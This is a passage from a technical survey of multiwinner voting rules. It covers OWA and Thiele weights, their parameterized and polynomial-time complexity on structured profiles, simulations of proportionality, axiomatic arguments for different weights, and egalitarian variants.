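For ℓ-best truncation, it is enough that n and ℓ are small. If K is at least nℓ, the group can choose every agent's ℓ favourite items. Otherwise K is less than nℓ, so it is small too. For the Chamberlin–Courant rule, ℓ = 1, so only n needs to be small.

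The method also works when the weights are equal except in the last few positions. Under (K−1)-best weights, each agent ignores one seat, so the algorithm only has to try the ways of grouping agents by the seat they ignore. A jury of ten can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so it could find its best committee by computing at most that many matchings, even though the problem is NP-hard in general.

Bredereck and colleagues give a weaker result when only n is small and ℓ may be large. A seat matters only through the set of agents who count it, and there are 2^n possible sets, so it is enough to guess how many seats belong to each set. This takes at most (K + 1)^(2^n) guesses, which is polynomial for any fixed n, but the exponent grows with n. Problems with such an algorithm belong to the class XP.

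### When a small number doesn't help

Complexity theorists show that a problem is unlikely to be FPT by proving that it is W[1]-hard, which means that an FPT algorithm for it would give one for the clique problem. The clique problem asks whether a network of m vertices contains h vertices that are all linked to one another. Trying every set of h vertices takes about m^h steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that keeps h out of the exponent of m.

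A small committee isn't enough to make the problem FPT. Yang and Wang (2023), in *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination*, report that PAV is W[1]-hard in K even if every voter approves only two candidates. This follows from turning a network into an election as in the proof for cubic graphs, but with d links at every vertex instead of three. The PAV score of K vertices is dK if no voter has two approved members, and lower otherwise. The PAV winner therefore shows whether the network has K vertices with no links between them, which is the clique problem with linked and unlinked pairs exchanged. The Chamberlin–Courant rule on approval ballots is W[2]-hard in K, which is at least as strong a sign of difficulty. Having few losing candidates doesn't make the problem FPT either, since Yang and Wang prove that both rules are W[1]-hard in m − K.

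The number of agents is more useful, but the results depend on the weights and the ballots. The table summarises what Bredereck and colleagues found or cite.

| Position weights | Approval utilities | Borda utilities |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ ones, then zeros | FPT in n | FPT in n and ℓ together, XP in n |
| 1, 1/2, ..., 1/K | FPT in n | open, but FPT approximation scheme |
| 0, 1, 0, ..., 0 | FPT in n | W[1]-hard in n, but FPT approximation scheme |
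| 0, ..., 0, 1 | FPT in n | open, but FPT approximation scheme |
| 1, 2, ..., K | FPT in n | FPT approximation scheme |
| some vectors of −1, 0 and 1 | W[1]-hard in n | – |

Approval ballots are easier because items with the same supporters are interchangeable. Ten agents can produce at most 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of item, however many items there are, so a committee can be described by how many items of each kind it contains. An integer program can find the best numbers, and Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 algorithm solves integer programs in FPT time with respect to the number of variables. A simpler method for the weights (0, ..., 0, 1) checks whether each set of agents has K approved items in common.

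The general method has a running time doubly exponential in n, according to *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* (Lassota and Sornat, 2026).

With Borda utilities, every item can be of a different kind. For the weights (0, 1, 0, ..., 0), Bredereck and colleagues start from a network whose vertices each have one of h colours, and turn the problem of finding a clique that contains every colour into an election whose number of agents depends only on h. The items are the vertices, the links and some fillers. The agents come in pairs with largely opposite rankings, so that most pairs give the same score whichever vertex or link of the right colours the committee contains. Other pairs rank each vertex directly below a block that contains its links. If a chosen link belongs to the chosen vertex, that vertex is both agents' second-best item in the committee. If it doesn't,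 one agent's second-best item is the link, which she ranks below the vertex, and the score falls. For h = 7, the construction needs 546 agents, whatever the size of the network.

### Negative weights

Bredereck and colleagues also consider negative weights. Their example is a department admitting PhD students, where each professor has utility 1 for students who share her interests and 0 for the rest. Those who do share her interests need supervision, so she may want a few but not many. Under the weights (1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1), she gets 1 point from one such student, 2 from two or three, 1 from four, and −1 from six, which is worse than the 0 she gets from none.

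These weights never rise, so the problem is still FPT in the number of professors. The weight vectors that make the problem W[1]-hard rise and fall between −1 and 1, so that a voter's score depends on the exact number of approved items. In the proof, each vertex is encoded as a number of items of one kind, and every pair of these numbers has a different sum. The number of approved items then identifies a pair of vertices, and the weights can reward exactly the pairs joined by an edge. Bredereck and colleagues leave open whether any nonnegative weights make the problem W[1]-hard on approval ballots.

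### Almost exact results for Borda utilities

For any fixed tolerance, an FPT approximation scheme finds a solution within that tolerance of the optimum in FPT time. Bredereck and colleagues obtain one for Borda utilities from the approval algorithms. They round each utility down to one of a limited number of levels, split each agent into one approval ballot per level, and solve the resulting approval election. The number of ballots depends on n and the tolerance, but not on the number of items. If K is at most m/2, every agent has K items worth at least half the maximum, so the optimum is large enough that the rounding error is negligible.

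This includes the minimum, for which Skowron and colleagues had no approximation algorithm with Borda utilities. However, the result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of approval ballots. For ten agents and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the proof uses 10,000 levels and up to 100,000 ballots.

### Approvals along a line

For larger groups, exact algorithms can rely on structured preferences instead. An approval profile is candidate-interval if we can arrange the candidates in a line so that each voter approves a consecutive run. This might happen if the candidates have positions on a left–right scale and each voter approves those close to her own position. A profile is voter-interval if we can arrange the voters so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive. For example, we could order the voters by age if each candidate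 appealed to one age group.

Elkind and Lackner conjectured in 2015 that PAV remains NP-hard on both kinds of profile. Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, showed that candidate-interval profiles are easy for PAV and every other Thiele rule with nonincreasing weights. His program has a variable y(c) for each candidate and variables x(i, 1), ..., x(i, K) for each voter, all between 0 and 1. It maximises

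Σ αk·x(i, k), summed over all voters i and positions k,

under two conditions. The y(c) must add up to K, and each voter's x(i, k) must add up to at most the sum of y(c) over the candidates she approves. If all variables are whole numbers, a voter with t approved committee members can set t of her variables to 1. Since the weights never rise, she does best with the first t, which gives her the correct score.

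Without the whole-number requirement, this is a linear program, which is easy to solve, but the solution may contain fractions of candidates. Whether it does depends on the table of coefficients in the constraints, which is called totally unimodular if every square part of it has determinant −1, 0 or 1. A linear program with a solution has one at a corner of the permitted region, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine all the variables. Solving these equations means dividing one determinant by another. If the table is totally unimodular, the divisor is 1 or −1, so the result is a whole number when the coefficients and limits are whole numbers.

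Tables of zeros and ones are totally unimodular if the ones in each row are consecutive. On a candidate-interval profile, each voter's row has this form, and so does the row for the committee size, which consists entirely of ones. Adding the columns for the x(i, k) keeps the table totally unimodular. Peters points out that a solver doesn't need to be given the order of the candidates. An ordinary integer programming solver starts with the linear program, so it finds the answer at its first step if the profile is candidate-interval and continues as usual if it isn't.

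On a voter-interval profile, the ones are consecutive in each column instead. This would also be enough without the committee-size row, but that row can spoil the property, as in this small election:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The determinant is −2, so the solution may contain halves. With two seats and Chamberlin–Courant weights, choosing half of each candidate gives every voter a full point, which is the most any actual committee can give. This fractional solution is also a vertex of the feasible region, so a solver may return it.

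### Two solutions for voter intervals

The complexity of PAV on voter-interval profiles remained open for about ten years, until two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms in 2026. Both algorithms work for all Thiele rules with nonincreasing weights, even if each voter has her own weight vector.

In April, *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (Manurangsi and Sornat, 2026) removed the row that fixes the committee size from the linear program. The program instead subtracts a penalty from the objective for each member, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. The remaining constraint matrix is totally unimodular, so the program has a whole-number solution at any penalty. Raising the penalty makes the best committee smaller, and the algorithm searches for a penalty at which the best committee has K members.

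In general, there may be no penalty per member that makes a committee of the required size optimal. Suppose nine voters form three groups of three. Each group has its own candidate, whom all three members approve, and a fourth candidate has two supporters in each group. Under Chamberlin–Courant weights, the best committees of one, two and three members score 6, 7 and 9. The second member adds 1 point and the third adds 2. If the penalty is more than 1, the best committee of one beats every committee of two, and if it is 1 or less, the best committee of three does, so no penalty selects a committee of two.

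Manurangsi and Sornat prove that this cannot happen on voter-interval profiles, because each extra place there adds no more to the best possible score than the one before. They take a committee of k − 1 members and one of k + 1, and treat each member as an interval of voters. They sort the left ends and the right ends separately, then pair them in order to form new intervals. This doesn't change how many intervals contain each voter. Assigning the new intervals alternately to two committees of k members then splits each voter's approvals as evenly as possible. An even split is best under nonincreasing weights, so the two new committees together score at least as much as the old ones. Finally, they replace the new intervals with real candidates without making any voter worse off. If the search produces only committees that are too small or too large, the same construction can combine two of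 them into an optimal one of the right size.

The main ideas came from Google's Gemini models. Gemini first proposed an incorrect algorithm based on network flows. When the authors pointed out the error, it suggested the Lagrangian method but repeatedly failed to prove that the scores behave as required. The authors then restated that step as a separate problem, and Gemini Deep Think proved it in its first response. They checked the proof, extended it to committees of any two sizes, and handled the case where the proof might use the same candidate twice.

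In May 2026, Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues showed in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* that Peters's original program always has a whole-number optimum on these profiles, although its table isn't totally unimodular. One candidate dominates another if her supporters include all of the other's and at least one more voter. Given a fractional solution, their algorithm shifts weight from dominated candidates to those who dominate them, without making any voter worse off. In the example above, A dominates B, so moving B's half to A elects A outright and leaves C and D competing for the other place. Once no more shifts are possible, none of the candidates with fractional weights dominates another. A voter-interval profile without domination is also candidate-interval, so Peters's theorem guarantees a whole-number optimum for the remaining places.

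This method is simpler and covers more profiles, including those where every voter and every candidate has an interval on a line and voters approve the candidates whose intervals overlap their own. For PAV and any other rule with positive, strictly decreasing weights, every optimal corner of the feasible region has whole-number coordinates, so an ordinary linear programming solver gives the winning committee directly.

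Avramidis and colleagues show that the Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-hard if the voters and candidates occupy parts of a branching tree instead of a line. Requiring a tree doesn't restrict the voters' preferences, because a star can represent any approval profile. The star has a centre and one branch for each candidate, and each voter occupies the centre and the tips of the branches of the candidates she approves.

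### Sparse approvals

Lassota and Sornat found another easy case, in which no candidate has more than two supporters. Each candidate then links two voters, so the problem resembles matching. They add a dummy voter with zero weights to support any candidate who has only one supporter, then replace the requirement of K candidates with one of 2K approvals in total. Each variable then appears in only two constraints, and integer programs of this kind can be solved in polynomial time, even though dropping the whole-number requirement can give fractional solutions. PAV and the Chamberlin–Courant rule are already NP-hard with three supporters per candidate, as the elections built from cubic graphs showed.

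Lassota and Sornat also prove that every Thiele rule is FPT in K and the largest number of supporters of any candidate, taken together. It follows that, with α1 = 1, these rules are FPT in the winning committee's total score. A candidate with many supporters would make the score high, as would a large committee in a large electorate, so a low score means either few voters or both a small committee and few supporters per candidate.

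### Rankings along a line

For rankings, the counterpart of candidate intervals is single-peakedness. A profile is single-peaked if we can arrange the items in a line so that each agent likes items less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Votes on a tax rate or a room temperature might be single-peaked. The six-agent profile is not, because three different items are each ranked last by some agent, and only the two items at the ends of the line can be ranked last in a single-peaked profile.

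On single-peaked rankings, OWA rules with nonincreasing weights can be computed in polynomial time for Borda utilities and any other utilities consistent with the rankings. These rules include harmonic Borda, ℓ-best truncation, and rules with arithmetic or geometric weights. The items an agent values above any given level form an interval. For example, if five temperatures are numbered in order and an agent ranks them 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, her top two are 3 and 4, and her top three are 2, 3 and 4. Splitting her ranking into approval ballots, as in the layer formula, therefore produces a candidate-interval profile. Peters obtains his result for OWA rules by combining his programs for PAV and the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

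For the Chamberlin–Courant rule, Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann had already found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2013, which builds the committee from left to right along the line. The same idea extends to weights that ignore each agent's favourite member. An agent's two best committee members are among the two nearest on each side of her peak, so the algorithm only has to keep track of four neighbouring members. With 100 items there are about 3.9 million such groups of four. The weights (0, 1, 0, ..., 0) and (0, 1, ..., 1) are hard to approximate in general, but here they can be solved exactly in polynomial time. The same is true of any weights that stay constant after a fixed position.

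The minimum is easier still. An agent's least-liked committee member is at one end of the committee, so moving the ends inward never lowers any agent's score. Some best committee therefore consists of K neighbouring items, and an algorithm can check all m − K + 1 such committees. For Hurwicz weights, an algorithm can try every pair of end items and solve a Chamberlin–Courant problem on the items between them. None of these methods covers the median, whose position depends on the size of the committee.

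A profile is single-crossing if we can arrange the agents in a line so that, for any two items, all who prefer the first are on one side of all who prefer the second. The agents who share a favourite of the committee members then form a consecutive block. An algorithm for the Chamberlin–Courant rule can therefore search step by step for the best division of the line into K blocks, giving each block its best single item.

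The problem is also easy for (K−1)-best weights when rankings are single-crossing. The agents who share a least-liked committee member again form a block, and from left to right these members appear in the order of the first agent's ranking, from the bottom up. An algorithm can go through the items in that order and decide whether to elect each one and which block will ignore it.

This approach fails for the cases in between. Suppose three agents rank three items c, a, d; c, d, a; and d, a, c. The profile is single-crossing, but the first and third agents have a in their top two and the second does not. If each agent approves her top two items, each item has a different pair of supporters, and no order of the three agents makes all three pairs consecutive, so the voter-interval algorithms of 2026 don't apply to such rankings. It appears to be open whether the best committee on single-crossing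 rankings is easy to find under harmonic weights, or when each agent counts her best two items in a large committee.

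## How the weights change who is elected

The weights also affect how many seats a group of like-minded voters can win. Suppose 100 voters are filling ten seats and form two camps, each approving only its own ten candidates. Giving a camp one more seat raises the committee's total score by the number of voters in that camp times the next position weight. If the weights are nonincreasing, the seats go to the ten largest of these products.

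| Position weights | Camps of 80 and 20 | Camps of 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| ℓ-best, ℓ = 7 | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 8–2 | 6–4 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 7–3 | 6–4 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 6–4 | 5–5 |
| 1, 0, ..., 0 | at least one each | at least one each |

With equal weights, the larger camp's tenth seat adds as much to the score as its first, so that camp wins all ten seats. With the weights (1, 0, ..., 0), only a camp's first seat adds to the score, so once each camp has one, it doesn't matter to the score who fills the other eight. Harmonic weights divide the seats in proportion to the camps' sizes. Multiplying a camp's size by these weights gives 80, 80/2, 80/3 and so on, which are the quotients of the D'Hondt method that France, Poland and other countries use to divide parliamentary seats between parties.

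Truncation counts only each voter's best ℓ items on the committee. If ℓ is at least half of the K seats, the larger camp gets exactly ℓ seats, whether it has 80 voters or 60. No single ℓ gives a proportional result in both elections.

### Three paths from K-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant

Few electorates divide so neatly, and rankings contain more detail than approvals. *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* therefore uses simulations to study three families of rules on Borda utilities:

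- **Truncation.** These are the ℓ-best rules, with ℓ running from K down to 1.
- **Harmonic powers.** The weights are 1, 1/2^q, 1/3^q and so on. K-Borda has q = 0, Harmonic Borda has q = 1, and the rule approaches Chamberlin–Courant as q grows.
- **Power norms.** An agent's score is the p-th root of the sum of her utilities' p-th powers. For p = 1 this is the sum, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

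An agent's score under harmonic powers is at most her best utility times the sum of the weights. With 20 seats, the Chamberlin–Courant committee therefore reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score for q = 2 and 96 per cent for q = 5.

If q is large enough, the rule elects a Chamberlin–Courant committee but breaks ties using the agents' second-best and later items, which is a practical advantage over Chamberlin–Courant itself. In 30,000 random elections with ten voters, ten candidates and four seats, Chamberlin–Courant had 2.1 winning committees on average and as many as 28. With q = 5, the average was 1.0002. A small q similarly breaks ties between K-Borda committees, and q = 1/10 reduced the average from 1.2 to 1.00003.

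### Elections in the plane

To see who wins, the same study placed 200 voters and 200 candidates at random in a square whose two dimensions could stand for two political issues. Each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the group elected 20 of them. The study ran 5,000 elections for each rule and mapped where the winners were. For rules that are hard to compute, it used a heuristic search.

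K-Borda elects a tight cluster in the middle of the square, where no candidate is far from anyone. Chamberlin–Courant winners are spread over most of the square. As ℓ falls, the winners move outwards, and at intermediate values the middle has fewer winners than the ring around it. Power norms also produce such a ring. Their maps look like K-Borda's up to about p = 4, then change abruptly, and approach Chamberlin–Courant's gradually after p = 17.

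Harmonic powers never leave the middle with few winners, probably because their weights fall gradually. A central candidate who is many voters' fifth- or tenth-best committee member still earns points under these weights, but earns none where truncation has set the weight to zero. Truncation and harmonic powers therefore elect different people at intermediate settings, even though both families run between the same two rules.

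The maps with a ring resemble the map for Bloc voting, but individual elections differ. In a single election, Bloc winners bunch together in a few parts of the square, and they form a ring only when thousands of elections are combined. Under truncation, the winners of each election are spread out much as they are on the map.

In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (2019), Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues measured this imbalance in elections of the same size. They divided the plane into quarters and calculated the variance of the number of winners in each. A perfectly balanced committee has five winners per quarter and a variance of 0. The table shows averages over 10,000 elections on a uniform square.

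| Rule | Variance |
|---|---|
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.77 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.99 |
| Harmonic Borda | 1.32 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 3.29 |
| K-Borda | 4.61 |
| Bloc voting | 17.79 |

K-Borda's high value is misleading because its winners crowd around the point where the quarters meet, so a small shift of the cluster moves many of them across a boundary. Bloc's imbalance is real. Oddly, when most voters and candidates are near the centre, Bloc also elects fewer people from there than from the surrounding area, because the many central candidates take votes from one another.

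Chamberlin–Courant committees are balanced, but the rule favours candidates near the edges of the square, who have fewer close rivals. Harmonic Borda covers the central area fairly evenly and leaves out candidates with extreme positions. For parliaments, Elkind and colleagues prefer the single transferable vote, which is not an OWA rule. It passes ballots on to later choices when a voter's first choice has won or been eliminated. They consider the single non-transferable vote much worse because it counts only first choices. In the elections of *Proportionality in Practice* (2025), however, the committees these two rules elected differed by only about 0.3 seats on average.

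An approximation algorithm can change who wins even when its committee scores well. The greedy algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant first picks the candidate with the most Borda points, who is almost always near the centre, and then avoids that candidate's neighbours. Its map therefore has a spike in the middle that the exact rule's map lacks.

These simulations draw voters and candidates from the same distribution, so they don't show what happens when the candidates are unrepresentative. Elkind and colleagues also warn that the plane is a poor model of taste in films, since many people like several unrelated genres.

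### Seats for parties

Boratyn and Stolicki add political parties to the simulations. They vary the number of parties from 3 to 10 and the number of seats per district from 1 to 24. For each combination they run 256 elections, each with 32 to 128 districts and 1,024 voters per district. Each party runs as many candidates in a district as there are seats. In the main models, voters and candidates have positions on a line or in a plane, a party's candidates cluster around its own position, and the voters of each district lean in a random direction.

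Rankings have no obvious equivalent of a party's vote share, so Boratyn and Stolicki define a party's score as its candidates' share of all the Borda points, approvals or first places, depending on the rule. They call an outcome allocation proportional if each party's share of the seats equals its score.

PAV, with each voter approving their top K candidates, usually came closest to this ideal. It had no significant bias towards large or small parties, and it improved as committees grew. K-Borda was usually the furthest away and strongly favoured large parties at every committee size. Bloc voting also favoured large parties, but less strongly. Harmonic Borda was more proportional than K-Borda, but it could be less proportional than Bloc when there were few parties.

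The paper's summary groups the single non-transferable vote with PAV, but its discussion adds that the rule over-represents small parties once committees exceed a certain size. Chamberlin–Courant was nearly as proportional as PAV when there were many parties. The two passages conflict on what happens with few parties and many seats. The summary reports a strong bias towards small parties, whereas the discussion says that large committees can concentrate the seats in fewer parties. A bias towards small parties seems more plausible, since additional seats for a large group add little to the score under this rule.

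Much of this ranking depends on the measure. Boratyn and Stolicki illustrate it with ten voters, three seats and two parties, A and B, with two candidates each. Six voters rank A's two candidates above B's, and the other four do the reverse. With suitable tie-breaking, all six rules in the study elect two candidates from A and one from B, so A gets 67 per cent of the seats. But A's score is 60 per cent by first places, 57 per cent by Borda points and 53 per cent by approvals. The same committee favours A by 7, 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on which rule elected it.

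The effect grows with the number of parties. Suppose one of ten parties fills the top K places on every ballot. PAV and K-Borda both give it every seat. The party has 100 per cent of the K-approval score, so PAV is perfectly proportional by that measure. But it has only about 19 per cent of the Borda points, because the other nine parties also receive points for their lower places. Measured by Borda points, K-Borda has a very large bias towards large parties, although it elects the same people as PAV from the same ballots.

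Comparisons between rules that use the same utilities avoid this problem, because a party's score doesn't depend on the position weights. K-Borda, Harmonic Borda and Chamberlin–Courant share one target, and Bloc and PAV share another. With both kinds of utility, harmonic weights brought the seats closer to the target than equal weights did, which is the study's best evidence about the effect of the weights. However, the Borda target is closer to an equal split than the parties' shares of first choices are, which helps rules that spread the seats widely.

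Boratyn and Stolicki report similar conclusions when they also apply position weights within each party's score. That check doesn't change the Borda points or approvals, so it doesn't resolve the question. They also suggest choosing one set of points and judging every rule by those points, which would resolve it.

### Which rules are OWA rules?

OWA rules on rankings belong to the larger class of committee scoring rules, which score a committee by its members' positions in each ranking. *Committee Scoring Rules* sorts the class into a hierarchy.

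The OWA class contains three groups of rules: rules that score each candidate separately, rules that count only a voter's best committee member, and top-K-counting rules. Any two groups share exactly one nontrivial rule. The first two share the single non-transferable vote, the first and third share Bloc, and the second and third share K-approval Chamberlin–Courant.

Decomposable rules are more general than OWA rules because they can use a separate table of points for each position. Suppose a customer buys the best T-shirt in a shop if it is among the top 10 per cent of all shirts on the market, and also buys the second-best if it is among the top 1 per cent. An OWA rule can't describe this, because it uses the same utilities in every position and can only scale them up or down. Power norms aren't decomposable, since the amount one item adds depends on how good the others are. The single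 transferable vote is not a committee scoring rule.

Nobody has yet found axioms that single out OWA rules among the committee scoring rules. Such axioms exist for several smaller groups of rules, and they help show the advantages of each choice of weights.

### The case for equal weights

If a prize jury extends its shortlist from five names to six, the original five should all stay on it. This requirement is called committee enlargement monotonicity. *Committee Scoring Rules* proves that a committee scoring rule meets it exactly when the rule scores candidates separately and uses the same points for every committee size. K-Borda meets it, but Bloc doesn't, because the number of candidates each voter gives a point to changes with the committee size, K.

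A rule with unequal weights can violate the requirement badly. In the earlier election with three groups of three voters, the Chamberlin–Courant rule fills a single seat with the candidate who has two supporters in each group, but when there are three seats it drops that candidate and elects each group's favourite.

A second axiom, non-crossing monotonicity, requires that a winning committee still win when one of its members moves up in a voter's ranking without overtaking another member. Among committee scoring rules, only those that score candidates separately guarantee this, although their points may depend on K. Harmonic weights on Borda utilities can fail. If a voter's third-best committee member rises by one place, the winning committee gains 1/3 of a point, but a rival committee in which the same candidate is her favourite member gains a full point and may overtake it. Nonincreasing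 weights on Borda utilities do guarantee the weaker property that a winning committee still wins when a voter's best few members of it all move up together.

A statistical argument also supports K-Borda. If an objectively best committee exists and the ballots are noisy judgements of it, then under a suitable model of the noise K-Borda is a maximum likelihood estimator, which means it picks the committee that makes the observed ballots most probable.

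In all these arguments, each candidate is judged separately. That suits a competition, but not an airline that wants variety or a parliament, where a group with 60 per cent of the voters could take every seat.

### The case for counting only the favourite

Two axioms together single out the rules that count only a voter's best committee member. The first requires a winning committee to keep winning if a voter's favourite member moves up in her ranking. The second, narrow-top consistency, requires that if at most K candidates are ranked first by any voter, all of them win. The second axiom seems right for an airline choosing films when each passenger will watch only one, since every passenger then gets her first choice.

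The second axiom also leads to the main objection. In an example adapted from *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant*, there are 40 candidates, 20 seats and 1,000 voters with identical rankings. Another 19 voters each rank first a different candidate from the majority's bottom 19, and otherwise agree with the majority. K-Borda and Harmonic Borda elect the majority's top 20. Chamberlin–Courant elects the majority's first choice and the 19 other voters' favourites, so fewer than 2 per cent of the voters decide 19 of the 20 seats. Each of these 19 voters gains only one Borda point, because the majority's first choice was already second on her ballot.

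Such extreme results occur only when support is very uneven. In Elkind and colleagues' simulations, Chamberlin–Courant winners represented 10 of the 200 voters on average, and about 80 per cent of them represented between 7 and 13.

### The case for weights in between

Dong and Lederer (2023) show in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules* that Thiele rules are exactly the rules for approval ballots that meet the following conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and a large enough group must be able to outvote a small one. If two electorates have some winning committees in common, exactly those must win when the electorates merge. A winning committee must still win if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it.

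Dong and Lederer then consider voters who each approve exactly one party's candidates. Equal weights are the only ones for which, whenever a party gets all its candidates elected, so does every party with more voters. Harmonic weights are the only ones for which, whenever a party gets all its candidates elected, so does every party with more voters per candidate.

Suppose there are three seats, 90 voters approve a party of three candidates, and 40 other voters approve a lone candidate. If the party won every seat, it would have 30 voters per seat, fewer than the lone candidate's 40, so the lone candidate should win one. Under equal weights the party wins all three, because its third seat adds 90 points. Under harmonic weights that seat adds 90/3 = 30 points, so the lone candidate wins it. If the lone candidate had only 20 supporters, the party should win all three seats. It does under harmonic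 weights, but under the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 its third seat would add only 10 points, so the lone candidate wins that seat.

This is a strong argument for harmonic weights if the aim is proportional representation on approval ballots, but it doesn't carry over to Borda utilities. Suppose the camps of 80 and 20 voters rank all 20 candidates, with their own ten first, and everyone agrees on the order within each ten. Harmonic Borda then divides the seats 7–3 instead of the proportional 8–2.

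Intermediate weights also fail the two monotonicity axioms that support K-Borda, which makes them hard to defend for shortlists. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) propose measuring how often a rule violates each axiom on different kinds of electorate. They find that the frequency depends heavily on the electorate, and that neural networks trained to choose committees can violate the axioms less often than established rules do.

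## Applying the ordered average across agents

In the rules so far, the ordered average combines one agent's utilities for the chosen items, and the group's score is the sum over the agents. A second ordered average can replace that sum. It sorts the n agents' utilities for the whole committee from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight of its position, and adds the results. Large weights at the start of the list give priority to the agents who do worst. Equal weights give the sum, and the weights (1, 0, ..., 0) give the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off agent.

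The table applies both to the six-agent profile with three places to fill.

| Items each agent counts | Highest sum | Worst-off agent gets | Highest minimum | Worst-off agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best 1 | {a1, a5, a6} | 5 | {a1, a5, a6} | 5 |
| best 2 | {a1, a2, a6} | 4 | {a1, a2, a4} or {a1, a4, a5} | 7 |
| all 3 | {a1, a2, a3} | 5 | {a1, a2, a4}, {a1, a3, a5} or {a1, a4, a5} | 7 |

In the second row, replacing a6 with a4 raises the lone agent's score from 4 to 7 and lowers the score of each agent in the pair from 9 to 7, so the total falls only from 49 to 48. If the group adds up the agents' scores, no nonincreasing position weights can elect {a1, a2, a4}.

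Truncation here means counting only the d worst-off agents, using a weight vector of d ones followed by zeros. It suits an organiser who knows that d of the agents will turn up, but not which ones, and wants the highest guaranteed total utility. If each agent counts their best two items, {a1, a2, a4} still ties for first place at d = 2. From d = 3 onwards, {a1, a2, a6} wins because it leaves only one agent badly off. Its three lowest utilities are 4, 9 and 9, which total 22, compared with 7, 7 and 7 for {a1, a2, a4}, which total 21.

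### Hardness in both directions

Skowron and colleagues suspected that the minimum would be computationally harder than the sum. Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues (2018), in *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules*, found that this depends on the rule.

| What an agent counts | Sum over agents | Minimum over agents |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points of all members (K-Borda) | easy | NP-hard |
| Members in her top K (Bloc) | easy | NP-hard |
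| Borda points of her favourite member (Chamberlin–Courant) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda points of her least-liked member (Pessimist) | NP-hard | easy |
| Whether her first choice is a member | easy | easy |

The Pessimist rule becomes easy to compute because we can minimise over agents and members in either order. We can score each item by the lowest utility any agent gives it and elect the K items with the highest scores. In the six-agent profile, the scores are 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the committee is {a3, a5, a6}.

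K-Borda's shortcut fails for a similar reason. It regroups a sum over agents and items by item, and the minimum over agents of a sum over items cannot be regrouped that way. For a fixed number of agents, an algorithm can go through the items one by one and record every combination of agents' totals that a partial committee can reach. Each total is below m², so each committee size has at most m^(2n) combinations. The exponent grows with n, and Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of agents, and also in K.

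The hardness proof for Bloc voting reduces from set cover, but a reduction from vertex cover also works. As in the NearlyBloc construction, each edge has an agent whose top K items are the edge's two ends and K − 2 private fillers. If every agent has at least one of her top K items on the committee, replacing each filler on the committee with an end of its agent's edge gives a vertex cover. Some committee therefore has a positive lowest score exactly when K vertices can cover all the edges. Any algorithm with a positive approximation ratio would distinguish these cases, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

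The greedy algorithm's 63 per cent guarantee also no longer holds. On approval ballots with Chamberlin–Courant weights, counting only the d worst-off agents gives a committee a score of d minus the number of agents with no approved member, or 0 if d or more agents have none. Feige's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish elections where some committee satisfies everyone from elections where every committee leaves about 37 per cent of agents unsatisfied. On the same assumption, if d is less than that share of the agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a positive approximation ratio.

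In practice, the choice between sum and minimum may matter little when agents count only their favourite member. Aziz and colleagues simulated elections in the plane with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, and the maps of winners for the two versions of Chamberlin–Courant were almost indistinguishable. Their motivating example for the minimum also fails to separate the two. Sixty per cent of voters rank a first and b second, 30 per cent do the reverse, both groups put c last, and the other 10 per cent rank c first and a and b last. They say that the sum version elects {a, b}, but with ten candidates {a, b} averages 8.2 points per voter and {a, c} averages 8.7.

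The minimum does not depend on how many agents share a ranking. Aziz and colleagues consider this useful when a committee should cover as many different opinions as possible, but it makes the fixed-majority criterion impossible to meet. It also gives a single outlier as much influence as a large group.

### Sorting the scores of one candidate

In a single-winner election, the group can sort the scores that each candidate receives from the voters. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, study rules of this kind, which resemble the judging of diving and skating, where officials drop the highest and lowest marks. In their example, four travellers rank six restaurants:

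- a, c, b, d, e, f
- b, c, a, d, e, f
- d, c, a, e, b, f
- e, b, a, d, f, c

The Borda winner is a with 14 points, ahead of b with 13 and c with 12. If we drop each restaurant's best and worst scores, c wins with an average of 4, because three travellers rank it second and only one ranks it last.

Dropping extreme scores protects against one eccentric judge, whereas egalitarian weights give the lowest score the most weight. If the weights strictly decrease from the lowest score to the highest, moving a point from an agent with 9 to one with 4 raises the average. The Pigou–Dalton principle in economics requires such a transfer to raise the result. With equal weights, the transfer doesn't change the average.

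All these rules are monotone, so a winner still wins if a voter moves it up. But Goldsmith and colleagues show that trimming can make the result depend on the size of the electorate. Suppose three voters rank five candidates in the orders abcde, bcade and deacb. If we drop each candidate's highest and lowest scores, b wins with an average of 3, against 2 for a. If we replace each voter with three identical ones, dropping the same number of scores removes a smaller share of them, and a beats b by 18/7 to 17/7. With at least three candidates and five voters, none of these rules always elects the candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote, when one exists.

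### Between two versions of Chamberlin–Courant

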